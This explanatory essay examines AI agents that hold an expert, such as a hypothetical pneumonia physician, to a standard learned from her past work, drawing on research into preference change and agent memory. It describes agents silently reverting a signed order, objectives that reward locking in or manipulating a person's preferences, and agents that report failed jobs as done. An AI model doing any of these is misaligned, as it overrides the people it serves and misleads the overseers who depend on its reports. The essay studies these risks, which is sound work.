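# Costs of an AI agent that freezes an expert at an earlier standard

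## What does it mean for an agent to freeze an expert at an earlier standard?

An AI agent freezes an expert at an earlier standard when it learns from past work how that person does the job, then treats later changes as mistakes because they differ from what it learned. An agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that carries out work in several steps, such as reading files, drafting documents, entering orders and checking results. Using an agent to compare an expert's current work with their earlier work can be useful, because people get tired, cut corners and pick up bad habits, and the comparison could reveal the decline. But experts also change because they have learned something, and an agent that resists every change will resist those improvements too.

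### How an agent learns one person's work

*Work Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents that do professional tasks, lists demonstrations and accepted work products among the things these agents learn from, so the expert doesn't have to write a manual.

*COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to extract working methods and rules of thumb from a person's design documents, code-review comments, emails and chat logs. The system saves these as a folder of text files, which an agent loads before it starts work. An engineer's folder might include a code-review checklist that puts authentication and input validation ahead of less important matters. When the agent gets the person wrong, a user can type a correction such as "she would push back here", and the system rewrites the relevant part.

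Edits are a steadier source of evidence about a person's preferences. *DoubleAgents* (2025) presents a system that plans and writes outreach emails for organisers. The system compares its draft with the version the user sends back, and a language model summarises the difference in a sentence. In one example, the user removed two people from an outreach plan and kept two others, both faculty members. An agent could infer that the user prefers faculty, but the edit doesn't show the reason for the change, and the user may have removed the first two only because they were away that week.

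People also don't always edit everything they would like to change. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) tests a training method on language models that simulate users, including a "weak user" who makes corrections for only some of their preferences in any one exchange. If such a user leaves something unchanged, that doesn't prove they approve of it.

People's stated preferences can be a poor guide to what they choose. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people make 750 choices about when they would want help with drafting. Participants ranked urgency as their most important reason, but it did not predict their choices. Systems built on stated preferences predicted the choices with 57.7% accuracy, against 61.3% for systems built on behaviour. The gap is small and the task is far from expert judgment,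 but skilled people can have a similar problem explaining what they do, as when a good cook is asked for a recipe.

Zhou and colleagues started their project because a team loses a coworker's judgment when that person leaves. By late May 2026 its code had about 18,500 stars on GitHub, though stars measure interest more than use. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) gives the example of doctors who turn their diagnostic experience into treatment procedures that an agent can follow.

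Whether the agents then do better work depends on what goes into them. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a report by a Shanghai company and Tongji University on their own platform, compares three agents on 177 professional questions. The model alone scored 70.63, an agent that could search practitioners' raw files scored 79.75, and an agent with experience extracted from those files and from interviews scored 89.58. On ordinary engineering tasks, however, *mimeo* (2026) tests files compiled from the public work of named experts and finds no statistically significant difference in the quality of advice after correction.

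*DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what an agent should take over from a person. It proposes a way to evaluate platforms on which someone's agent does work for outside clients. One of the evaluation's eight dimensions is expertise inheritance, which means turning a particular person's knowledge, methods, judgment and professional standards into abilities the agent can apply. The paper likens the agent to an apprentice and distinguishes inheritance from role-play, since an agent can talk like the poet Li Bai without inheriting any professional skill. To test for inheritance, an evaluator would run the same base model on new tasks with and without the person's materials, and check whether the materials help it spot key issues, choose suitable methods and make fewer errors.

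The model, the materials and the configuration stay fixed throughout that test. Li and colleagues assess learning from later experience separately, asking whether updates entrench incorrect rules and whether an agent retains obsolete information indefinitely. Separating the two is sensible, but it means an agent could score perfectly on inheritance and still be frozen, matching the expert only as they were when the materials were collected. The framework has no results yet, and its agents serve clients rather than police the people they represent.

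Fixing a standard is often deliberate. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) turns the reasoning of expert panels into written standards for automated judges of AI news reporting. Once the labelling rules are final, the standards don't change, so engineers adjust the judge to match the experts and never the reverse. This is useful for scoring AI models, but it causes problems when someone applies a fixed standard to a working expert.

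The proposal to hold experts to their earlier standard dates back to at least 2020. *A Better Way to Onboard AI* (Babic, Chen and colleagues, 2020) suggested that companies introduce AI in phases. First, the system learns an employee's past choices and offers the most likely one as a starting point. Later, it alerts employees when they are about to make a choice that is inconsistent with their own history, because people who make many decisions in a row may be tired or distracted. The article acknowledges that the AI is not always right, but it does not discuss employees who have changed their minds for a good reason.

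### A physician changes her prescribing

In a hypothetical case, an agent spends two years learning from the antibiotic orders of a hospital physician who treats many patients with pneumonia. During that time, she orders ten days of treatment for a typical patient. In the third year, she begins to order five.

Her *standard* is what she counts as work done well, including the parts she could not put into words, such as the look of a patient who is not ready to go home. The *learned standard* is the agent's model of her standard, inferred from the record of her past practice. The two can differ even when the agent has predicted every order correctly. For example, the agent may have learned "treat for ten days" when her standard was "treat for long enough to cure and no longer", which for two years meant ten days.

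Several projects that build such models acknowledge this gap. *KUPAS MASTER* notes that repeated behaviour is evidence of a habit but does not make the habit mandatory, and that the record of a successful intervention may omit the conditions that made it work. *Notes2Skills* (2026), which turns laboratory notebooks into instructions for agents, does not claim to recover expertise that the scientist never wrote down. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) measures what agents learn from working with people. The agents absorbed 70.4% to 73.7% of the human expertise about surface form and terminology, but two methods of adaptation missed 60.1% and 50.0% of the expertise about what to highlight in a chart and how. An agent of this kind would probably get the physician's ten days right but miss much of her reasoning about when to stop.

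Each five-day order is a *departure*, a decision that differs from what the learned standard predicts. The term doesn't imply blame. A departure is part of *evolution* if she has good reason for the change, such as new evidence, better tools or different cases. It is part of *erosion* if her practice is gradually slipping without good reason, through fatigue, haste, habit or pressure.

Her change to a five-day course would be evolution if she had read a trial in which five days cured as many patients as ten, if the laboratory had a new test that shows when she can safely stop, or if the hospital were sending her younger patients with milder disease. But if the wards were full, a shorter course freed a bed sooner, and she had stopped checking whether her patients were ready, the change would be erosion. In either case, the order on the screen would be for five days of the same drug at the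 same dose.

Even a thousand orders would prove only that she has changed, not why. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) defines a "clinician practice phenotype" as a recurrent pattern in how a clinician gathers information, interprets evidence and selects treatment across comparable cases. To establish one, researchers would have to compare all of that while accounting for differences in the patients each clinician sees, and a list of orders contains only the treatments. Showing that a doctor's pattern has changed for the worse can hardly be easier than establishing the pattern itself.

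So the agent can err in two directions.

| | The agent treats the departure as erosion | The agent lets the departure pass |
|---|---|---|
| **The change is evolution** | *False alarm*: it resists a shorter course that she has good reason to use | Correct: she treats patients in the better way |
| **The change is erosion** | Correct: it catches the slide | *Miss*: patients go home undertreated and nobody notices |

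Health services already face this pair of errors when they compare hospitals and doctors with their peers. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* notes that low performers can expect intense scrutiny and may lose patients, while failing to identify poor performance may put patients in danger. Comparing a physician with her own past involves the same trade-off. As long as the agent sees only orders, making it quicker to object to five days will catch more erosion but also obstruct more evolution.

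### From a draft to a block

The agent could hold the physician to the earlier standard in five ways. From mildest to strongest, it could draft the old way, flag her decision, demand a justification, silently revert the order, or block it openly.

When an agent drafts an expert's orders, she opens the form and it already reads ten days. She can change it, but on a busy afternoon she may not. The usual harm is that an obsolete method persists though nobody has decided to keep it. *ClinicNet* (2020) describes a related system that uses similar earlier cases to predict what a hospital clinician will order. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which 201 people repeated a choice task over five rounds and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. The accuracy of the predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people's choices changed,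 while the prediction method stayed the same. The participants were not experts at work, and they saw predictions rather than drafts, but a drafting agent could also come to look more accurate by shaping the decisions it predicts.

A *flag* is a warning that a decision departs from the learned standard. The expert can *override* it by going ahead anyway. One needless flag wastes a few seconds of her time. After many of them, she stops attending to the agent's warnings (alert fatigue) and may click past a flag that points to real erosion.

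The agent may require her to give a reason before the order goes through. This is useful because it collects information that the orders lack, but it also puts the burden of proof on change, since she must defend prescribing five days but not ten. She may spend time writing a reason, type "clinical judgment" in the box, or go back to ten days in the cases where she is least sure, which delays the use of the new evidence in her patients' care. Babic and colleagues' proposal also allows for stricter controls, through company rules on when an employee must follow the AI's instruction or refer it to a superior.

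A *block* stops or reverses her decision. In a silent block, the agent changes five days back to ten after she has signed. The new evidence then never affects the patient's treatment, and she cannot object because she does not know about the change. The record also now shows a ten-day order under her name, so an agent that keeps learning from it will count its own reversal as proof that she still prefers ten days.

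With an open block, she can at least see that the system has rejected her order. But the patient may have to wait while she looks for someone who can lift the block, and whoever controls the agent now has authority over her craft. If her standard really has eroded, an open block protects patients more firmly than anything else on the scale, which is why a hospital might want one.

### What kinds of evidence exist

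There appears to be no published field study of an agent that learned from one expert and then policed that same expert. The closest studies are of hospital systems that learn from many clinicians. *Machine learning for medication error detection*, a research review, lists a prospective study of one such system, MedAware, at a hospital in Israel. *A Machine Learning Application to Classify Patients at Differing Levels of Risk* explains that MedAware raises an alert when an order deviates from the predominant prescribing pattern in similar patient situations. In clinical use, it analysed 78,017 prescriptions and raised 282 alerts, according to *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*, and clinicians stopped or changed 135 of the prescriptions. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports that a similar system, MedGuard, raised alerts on 2.28%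 of 438,596 prescriptions, and that clinicians accepted 56.55% of its recommendations.

Those figures show that clinicians will act on alerts from a learned model when the alerts are few. They are less informative about the physician with the five-day courses, because MedAware and MedGuard compare a doctor with other doctors, and she would stand out only if she changed before her colleagues did. Much of what the systems catch, such as an outlying dose or two overlapping drugs, may also be simple slips, which are neither evolution nor erosion. If an agent catches slips well, clinicians could come to trust its alerts about gradual change too, without evidence that those alerts are reliable.

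Work on individual histories has barely begun. *Machine learning-based prediction of low-value care for hospitalized patients*, which tries to predict when clinicians will order the blood product albumin, proposes using an individual clinician's past patterns as a next step. It aims to prompt doctors towards better-supported practice, so it would use the personal history to help change how they practise. *DoubleAgents* did learn from individuals in real use, but only in three deployments with two organisers, and these lasted 4 to 12 days, which is too short for anyone's craft to develop or decline.

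The remaining evidence is indirect. Studies of rule-based medical alerts show how clinicians respond to warnings, but people wrote those rules, and no agent learned them from the clinician. Tests of agent memory measure whether a system replaces old information with new information, usually with no expert present. Formal models describe what a system would do if it inferred a person's preferences and acted on them, but their assumptions may not hold in a hospital. Research on judgment compares experts with rules and with their own earlier decisions, but most of it involves no agent.

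## Why would an agent mistake improvement for erosion?

An agent can resist the physician's five-day courses for two reasons. Its designers may have set it to serve the preferences she held when it learned from her, in which case it will resist even with a perfect record of how she has changed. Or they may have meant it to serve her current preferences, but it fails to register that these have changed. The repair depends on which reason applies, because a better memory won't help an agent designed to serve her earlier preferences.

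An agent with either fault mistakes improvement for erosion only if it also treats the gap between her old and new practice as a sign of decline. Designers can easily build in this mistake when they give the agent a record of her past practice.

### An objective that favours the past

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, and moves to a new state with a certain probability. A reward function scores each move, and the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) has the highest expected total score. The standard model has a single reward function that never changes, so it has no natural way to represent a person who changes her mind.

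Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the model to include a person who changes. Their Dynamic Reward Markov decision process keeps the states and actions and adds a set of "cognitive states", which cover anything in a person that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state, written θ, has its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>. At every step, the outside world and the person's cognitive state can change, and the system's actions can affect both. The same event can therefore get different scores, depending on the person's cognitive state when it is evaluated.

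To add up a total, designers now have to decide whose scores count at each step. One option is the initial-reward objective, which uses the person's cognitive state at the start, θ<sub>0</sub>, all the way through:

$$\text{total} = R_{\theta_0}(x_0) + R_{\theta_0}(x_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_0}(x_{H-1})$$

Here H is the number of steps, and x<sub>t</sub> consists of the state at step t, the system's action and the state that follows. The step number rises, but the subscript on θ stays at 0, so however much the person changes, the system earns points only for what she would have liked at the beginning.

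Carroll and colleagues point out that a common way of building AI systems may come close to this. Developers first learn a model of what people like, then train the system to score well on that model over a long series of interactions. In one of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user called Charlie while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

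A system that judges by an outdated standard may also have an incentive to keep the person from changing at all, which is called *reward lock-in*. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with a cooking game played by a person and a robot. The person starts out caring about the team's score and about delivering finished dishes, and has no interest in carrying onions. But each onion she carries makes her enjoy that job more. At one point she could raise the score by taking an onion back to the pot with almost no extra effort. A robot that follows the initial-reward objective has an incentive to block her, because carrying a single onion would change her tastes, and she would then spend time on work she did not originally value.

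The same arithmetic applies to the physician. Suppose 100 patients with pneumonia arrive in the third year, and the agent earns one point for each ten-day order and nothing for a five-day order, because she preferred ten days when it learned from her. After treating 20 patients for ten days, she decides to try five on the next and to switch for good if that goes well. If the agent lets the order through and the trial succeeds, it ends the year with 20 points. If it talks her out of the trial and she stays at ten days, it ends with 100. Objecting gains the agent 80 points, even if five days would have cured her patients just as well. An agent that looked only one order ahead would still favour ten days, but it would gain nothing extra from stopping her switching for good.

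Much depends on whether the agent learned her aim of curing patients without needless treatment, or only the ten days. If it learned the aim, a trial favouring five days would support the new practice even by her original standard. The trial changed her belief about what cures patients, though her values may be the same as before. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief generally shouldn't count as a change in a person's reward function, but they point out that current methods for learning preferences mix beliefs, moods and biases in with preferences. An agent that learned only "ten days" has stored an old belief about medicine as if it were one of her values.

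Carroll and colleagues warn that regular retraining may not be enough to fix this, because a person whose preferences the system has locked in may express them again. If the agent's objections have kept the physician at ten days, the new orders used for retraining will also be for ten days.

This result about incentives comes from small invented examples, which prove that the problem can occur but can't show how often it would occur in a hospital. The initial-reward objective also doesn't always favour keeping people as they are. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry, changing his preferences and leaving him miserable. Many of today's agents also work from a text file of someone's habits and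 have no explicit score to maximise over a year. Still, an agent told to "hold her to this checklist" judges every later order by θ<sub>0</sub>, even if nobody wrote down the formula.

### Scoring by current preferences isn't safe either

If the problem comes from using old preferences, designers could instead score each step by what the person prefers at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective, which replaces θ<sub>0</sub> in the formula with θ<sub>t</sub>. The agent would then have no reason to mark down a five-day order from a physician who now thinks five days is right.

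But it would have a reason to change what she believes. Carroll and colleagues show this with a man called Bob, whose AI system can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. His scores depend on who he is at the time:

| | The system leaves Bob alone | The system shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| **Scored by Bob as he is now** | 10 | −100 |
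| **Scored by Bob as a conspiracy theorist** | −100 | 100 |

Leaving Bob alone earns 30 points over three steps. Showing him conspiracy theories loses 100 points at the first step, while he still objects, and then earns 100 at each of the next two, for a total of 100. So over three or more steps, a system that maximises the real-time total will convert him, although he would have hated the idea at the start. A system with the initial-reward objective won't convert him. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when that system learns his preferences, it will keep him one, and will pull him back if he drifts away from those beliefs.

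The physician is easier to please when she is less careful. Suppose she corrects 20 of every 100 drafts when she checks them and none when she doesn't. An agent that earns a point for each draft she accepts will get 80 points if she checks and 100 if she doesn't, so it gains if she becomes less careful, perhaps because it keeps reassuring her that the drafts are fine. An agent that serves her old preferences will tend to raise false alarms, but one that serves her current preferences could miss erosion and even help cause it.

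Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either can reward influence that the person wouldn't want or is so cautious that the system may do nothing in many settings. One uses the preferences that the person would have developed without the system. That would let the physician change her mind after reading a trial on her own, but the improvement wouldn't count if the agent had shown her the trial. Better engineering won't answer the old philosophical question behind all eight, which is whether a person's earlier or later self should decide.

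### A memory that fails to update

An agent can also resist the new practice even when its objective is correct. Its developers may want it to follow the physician's current standard, but it may act on the old one because it never connected the evidence of her change to the preference that changed.

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested language models for this failure using simulated users. They decided what each user preferred and which life events would change those preferences, then had language models write six months of conversations to match. The user mentions the event without stating the new preference. In one example, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct frameworks. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model being tested has to pick the best of several replies.

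Each question has five possible answers, and when a preference has changed, one of the wrong answers fits the old preference. A model that picks it has probably retained the old preference and failed to update it. The researchers can mark the answers with some confidence because they wrote the changes themselves. They couldn't do this with real conversations, because chat histories don't record when or why a preference changed.

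The test has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, whose histories average about 163,000 tokens (word fragments). Of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 52.8% correct. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Models could score below chance because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the history.

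The models showed a small but consistent bias toward old preferences. Their low scores alone don't show this, because they did badly whether a preference had changed (25.1% right on average) or not (27.9%). But when the old preference was one of the options, they chose it in 29.2% of their wrong answers, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options. All 25 models exceeded that 25%, and all 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones.

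None of those 25 models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the results for two newer ones are more informative. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon a sample of 200 questions about changed preferences. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra got 28.5% right and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. When the researchers kept only the relevant conversations, typically about 5,300 tokens, the scores were no better, at 27.0% and 58.0%. Finding the evidence in a long history was therefore not the main obstacle.

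Accuracy did improve when the user added one sentence stating the change outright. Gemini 4 Argon's rose 11 points to 69%, and GPT-6 Astra's rose 22 points, but only to 49%. A paraphrase that conveyed the new preference without naming it worked nearly as well, so the models weren't just matching words.

Li and colleagues checked whether the questions were fair, since a new job doesn't force anyone to give up Socratic discussion. For 60 questions, they showed three people the old preference and the conversation about the life event. A majority chose the intended new preference 86.7% of the time. These people had much less to read than the models did in the main test, but their answers suggest that the change usually follows from the event.

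The physician will probably give her agent the same kind of indirect evidence. She may mention a conference, or complain about learning to use the laboratory's new test, without writing "my standard for pneumonia has changed". If the HorizonBench result carries over to medicine, telling the agent this would help, but she would first have to realise that it needed to be told.

### How a search brings back the old preference

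Many agents search a person's history for the passages that look most relevant to a task instead of reading all of it. In *HorizonBench*, Li and colleagues replaced the full history with such a search, and accuracy fell for every model they tried it on. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of the questions, slightly below the 22.1% expected from a random selection of the same size. A conversation about a promotion or a diagnosis shares few words with a question about how someone likes to receive advice, so the search misses it.

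In the physician's case, a search for "pneumonia" and "antibiotic" would return two years of ten-day orders but would probably miss her message to a colleague about an interesting talk.

*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a case of this involving food. It tests agents that order meals, book travel and run other errands for 56 simulated users, whose preferences change an average of about 48 times each. One user gave up spicy food for light Cantonese cooking in March. Three months later, an agent that searched her past records still got old orders for hotpot and hot-and-sour noodles as its top results. In September, when she asked for something sweet, its best match was a spicy Sichuan meal from four years earlier.

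Another version of the agent kept a short summary of her preferences and rewrote it whenever new records arrived. The summary included her complete switch to light food. Over her 20 tasks, the rewriting agent outscored the searching one by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, although Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to several missed preferences, including her minimum rating for restaurants. She is one simulated user, picked to illustrate the problem.

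Rewriting conversations as notes doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *HorizonBench*, Li and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon to write notes on the relevant conversations and record any preference that had changed and why. The models scored 21.5% and 42.0% when they answered from these notes, worse than when they read the conversations directly. If a model doesn't see that a promotion has changed what someone wants, it won't put the change in its notes and will later answer without that evidence.

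Assuming that nothing has changed is often reasonable, which may help explain why people overlook the problem. To make their simulated users realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and collected 83,024 preference ratings. Participants described a planned experience, chose six of their preferences it might affect, and rated these before the event and again two weeks after it. After 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An agent that ignored life events would miss these large shifts and still be roughly right most of the time. But with a threshold of one point instead of three, the share of events rises to 69.6%, so smaller changes are common.

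Those figures come mostly from people under 40 who work in data annotation or AI training, and they cover topics such as food, daily routine and attitudes to risk. They don't measure how often a doctor or an engineer revises a professional standard.

### Experience that stops an agent from checking

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, give a reason to be careful about trusting an agent more the longer it has worked with someone. They had agents built on six language models do small jobs with a calendar, a task list and a mail program, then changed how the software worked without announcing it.

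In one case, the researchers renamed the calendar field for people invited to a meeting from "attendees" to "guests". When the agent made its next request, it had an up-to-date description of the tool that listed "guests", but it still wrote "attendees". The calendar accepted the request, ignored the unrecognised field and saved a meeting with nobody invited. The agent told the user that it had scheduled the event.

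Experience made the clearest difference when the documentation was incomplete. For example, it might give task priority as a number from 1 to 4 without specifying which end was urgent. Agents with no experience of the tool had to guess, and succeeded 63% of the time. Agents whose experience was still valid succeeded every time. Agents with experience from before the change succeeded only 23% of the time, which was worse than having no experience.

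Outdated experience did even more damage when the documentation was complete, so missing documentation wasn't the underlying cause. In those tests, inexperienced agents succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the type of change, and agents with outdated experience in only 26% to 49%. One search would have found the answer. When only the documentation listed the right fields, agents without experience looked them up in every run, but at most 6% of experienced agents looked anything up before acting, whether their experience was valid or out of date. One agent noticed that the current description no longer included a field it had used before, but used the field anyway because the tool had accepted it last time.

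Agents with outdated experience did worse as they gained more of it. They succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task of the same kind, 33% after three, and 26% after ten. They also gave users almost no hint that anything was wrong. In the tests with complete documentation, 347 of the 348 failed runs ended with a report that the job was done.

Telling the agents that the software had been updated raised their success rate only from 46% to 50%. In *HorizonBench*, one sentence about the change made a large difference, but that sentence described the user's new preference, while the update notice only referred the agents to the documentation. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that "I now treat typical pneumonia for five days" would do more to correct the physician's agent than "my practice has changed".

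Xu and colleagues changed tools but not people, and the six models don't include the strongest of late 2026. But if agents treat people as they treat calendars, two years of accepted ten-day drafts would make the physician's agent less likely to check whether ten days is still right. A new agent with no history might at least look up the current guideline.

### Why distance from the record stands in for decline

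In all three sets of tests, agents acted on old information, but none accused a person of getting worse. Drafting ten days for a physician who now prefers five is the same kind of failure. To flag her five-day order as erosion, the agent would also have to judge the difference a decline. The tests don't measure how often an agent would do that. The reason to expect it is the material the agent has to learn from.

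Developers usually teach a program to tell two things apart by giving it labelled examples of both, such as emails that people have marked as spam or as genuine. The physician's agent would need some departures labelled "evolution" and others labelled "erosion", but her record contains neither. The agent learned what is normal for her from those two years of orders, so almost everything in them counts as normal. They can't include the five-day courses that she hasn't yet begun to order, or a note that these are better. If she switched from one drug to another during that time, the switch has no label either.

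The agent can measure how much a new order differs from the usual one. If its job is to catch decline and it has no other information, it uses that difference as a proxy for decline.

The stand-in works well enough for slips, since a dose ten times the usual one is probably a typing error. With gradual change, it could easily mislead the agent. Suppose haste leads the physician to order nine days instead of ten, and some months later eight. An agent that regularly refreshes its record may never object, because each order is close to the ones just before it. But if a convincing trial led her to go from ten days to five within a week, the agent would object to the improvement. If it instead compared every order with the original two years of orders, it would eventually catch the decline, but it would also keep objecting to five-day orders for as long as she worked there.

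More data about her preferences wouldn't necessarily fix this. Carroll and colleagues compare Bob's case with that of Diana, who is lying tired on the couch and scrolling through her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once she has exercised she is glad of it and wants more. The scores in the two cases are identical, yet many people would say the system should leave Bob alone, and at least some would say it should nudge Diana. A formula that uses only those scores can't treat the two cases differently.

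The same problem arises with the physician, whose five-day orders look the same whether a trial or a shortage of beds prompted them. The agent also cannot expect to work out from her behaviour alone which changes came from fatigue and which from judgment. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a person's biases cannot, in general, be learned from behaviour alone, because the same choices fit many combinations of what she wants and how she errs. To tell a good reason from a bad one, the agent would need other information, such as the results of the trial, whether she still examines her patients before stopping treatment, and how many of them fall ill again after going home.

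## What is lost when the agent resists a change that new evidence supports?

If the physician overrides every flag on her five-day courses, the flags waste her time but don't affect her patients. If she gives in to some, those patients take an antibiotic for ten days when five would have been enough. So the loss depends on how often a warning changes a doctor's decision and how much worse off the patient is as a result.

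No field study of a learned agent is available, so the best evidence comes from a fixed rule in hospital software. The rule warned doctors against one family of antibiotics whenever a patient's record listed a penicillin allergy, and it stayed the same after the evidence behind it changed. In 2017, one large health system switched the warning off while its neighbour left it on.

### A rule that outlived its evidence

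Penicillin and the cephalosporins, another family of antibiotics, share a chemical structure called the beta-lactam ring. Doctors long suspected that this ring caused penicillin allergy, which would mean that anyone allergic to penicillin might also react to a cephalosporin. Challen (2026) traces the worry to the 1960s in *Cephalosporins Should be Avoided in Patients with Penicillin Allergy*, a review that disputes the belief in its title. A 1976 review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* advised doctors to avoid all cephalosporins in patients with a past immediate allergic reaction to penicillin.

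The figure that stuck was that 10% of patients with a penicillin allergy would also react to a cephalosporin. Accounts differ on where it came from. A pharmacist's column, Healio's *Navigating cephalosporin prescribing in patients allergic to penicillin* (2025), attributes it to small, selective sets of cases. The Canadian Society of Allergy and Clinical Immunology's *Practical guide for evaluation and management of beta-lactam allergy* attributes it mainly to early batches of cephalosporins that contained traces of penicillin. If the Canadian account is right, the warning may have been correct for those early drugs and become wrong as cephalosporins got purer.

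Later research attributed the allergic reactions to a side chain attached to the ring, which varies from drug to drug, rather than to the ring itself. Cefazolin, a cephalosporin that surgeons use to prevent infections, has a side chain unlike any penicillin's. Challen cites a pooled analysis of 77 studies in which 44 of 6,001 patients with a penicillin allergy (about 0.7%) were also allergic to cefazolin.

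Most of the allergy labels are also wrong. According to Healio, more than 95% of people who report a penicillin allergy can take penicillin. Many got the label as children after a stomach upset or a viral rash. Of those with a true allergy, about 80% lose it within ten years.

NEJM Journal Watch notes that almost all electronic record systems still warned doctors not to give cephalosporins to these patients. Challen points out that two official sources, the US label for cephalosporins and the British national formulary, still mention 10%.

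People do die of allergic reactions to cephalosporins, so there was a serious reason for caution. A British registry recorded six deaths after a first dose between 1992 and 1997, and four of those patients were allergic to amoxicillin or penicillin. But the substitutes carry risks too. In a British survey of severe allergic reactions around surgery, which Challen also cites, the rate for teicoplanin was 17 times the rate for the cephalosporin cefuroxime. More than half of the patients who reacted to teicoplanin had told their doctors before the operation that they were allergic to penicillin, so some of them may have received the riskier drug because of that reported allergy.

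### One region switches the warning off

Kaiser Permanente runs hospitals and clinics across California. Its southern region removed the warning in December 2017, after its infectious disease specialists had reviewed the research, while its northern region kept the warning. *Association Between Removal of a Warning Against Cephalosporin Use* (Macy, McCormick and colleagues, 2021) used this difference as a natural experiment, in which the comparison groups arise without researchers assigning them.

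The study compared antibiotic use in the year before the change and the year after it, across 4.2 million patients and 10.7 million courses of treatment. Patients counted as allergic if their record listed a penicillin allergy, even if nobody had confirmed it, because the listing itself triggered the warning. The change shouldn't have affected treatment in three groups: patients without a listed allergy in each of the two regions, and patients with a listed allergy in the north.

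| Cephalosporins as a share of antibiotic courses | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| **Penicillin label, south (warning removed)** | 17.9% | 27.0% |
| **Penicillin label, north (warning kept)** | 15.3% | 16.2% |
| **No label, south** | 25.8% | 26.4% |
| **No label, north** | 23.7% | 24.4% |

The share rose by less than one percentage point in each of the three comparison groups and by 9.1 points in the group that the change affected. After adjusting for age, sex and ethnicity, and for the trends in the other groups, Macy and colleagues put the relative increase at 47%, with a 95% confidence interval of 38% to 56%. (This is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't match the raw percentages exactly.)

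The share among labelled patients rose by 9.1 points in the south and 0.9 in the north, so removing the warning accounts for about 8.2 points. Southern doctors gave labelled patients 349,847 courses in the year after the change, and 8.2% of that is roughly 29,000 courses, or nearly 80 a day. This estimate is crude because it assumes that the south would have followed the northern trend if it had kept the warning, and it does not adjust for differences between the two regions' patients. On the same assumptions, the warning diverted about 26,000 courses in the north that year.

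As cephalosporin use rose in the south, doctors prescribed some second-line drugs less often. Clindamycin fell from 13.7% to 11.4% of labelled patients' courses and quinolones from 12.8% to 10.5%, while both barely changed in the north. Penicillin stayed at about 2%, although most of these patients could probably have taken it. Removing the warning corrected the software's advice about cephalosporins but left the doubtful allergy labels in place.

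Even before the change, 17.9% of labelled patients' courses in the south were cephalosporins, so many doctors were already overriding the warning. The warning still changed tens of thousands of decisions a year, which shows that a flag can hold back a new practice even when doctors can override it.

### Whether patients did better

The removal did no measurable harm. Macy and colleagues found no significant difference in anaphylaxis, the most dangerous kind of allergic reaction. Southern patients with a penicillin label developed a new cephalosporin allergy after 1.0% of their cephalosporin courses before the change and 0.9% after it.

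It also had no measurable benefit. The researchers counted treatment as a failure if the patient started a different type of antibiotic within 30 days. The odds of failure among labelled patients in the south rose by 2% relative to the other groups, which could easily be chance. Deaths, days in hospital and three kinds of infection did not change significantly either.

Dilution may be part of the explanation. The researchers looked for a change in outcomes among all labelled patients, but the removal changed the drug in only about 8 in 100 of their courses. Suppose the switch halved those patients' risk of *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can cause. The overall rate would have fallen by only about 4%, and the study's confidence interval runs from a 16% fall to a 22% rise, so the researchers could have missed a benefit of that size. The result for treatment failure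 is harder to explain by dilution. Its interval runs only from a 1% fall to a 5% rise, which leaves little room for a large benefit even among the patients who switched.

The second-line drugs may also never have been as harmful as they looked. Patients with a penicillin label do have worse outcomes, including a 23% higher rate of *C. difficile* infection in the Kaiser data. Their substitute antibiotics may be the cause, but these patients may also have been sicker to begin with. In a study of joint replacements that Challen summarises, 7 of 809 patients who received cefazolin (0.9%) developed a surgical-site infection, compared with 12 of 319 who received clindamycin or vancomycin (3.8%). But doctors chose which drug each patient got, so these groups may also have differed from the start.

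Macy and colleagues established that the warning changed the choice of drug on a large scale, against the current evidence about allergy, but not that it made patients sicker. Their study was retrospective, and something else that changed in the south at the same time could account for part of the difference. Challen mentions an ongoing randomised trial of a decision tool that encourages cephalosporins before surgery. That trial might give a firmer answer.

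### Hospitals that did the same

Several other hospitals have since removed or narrowed the warning, with very different effects on prescribing.

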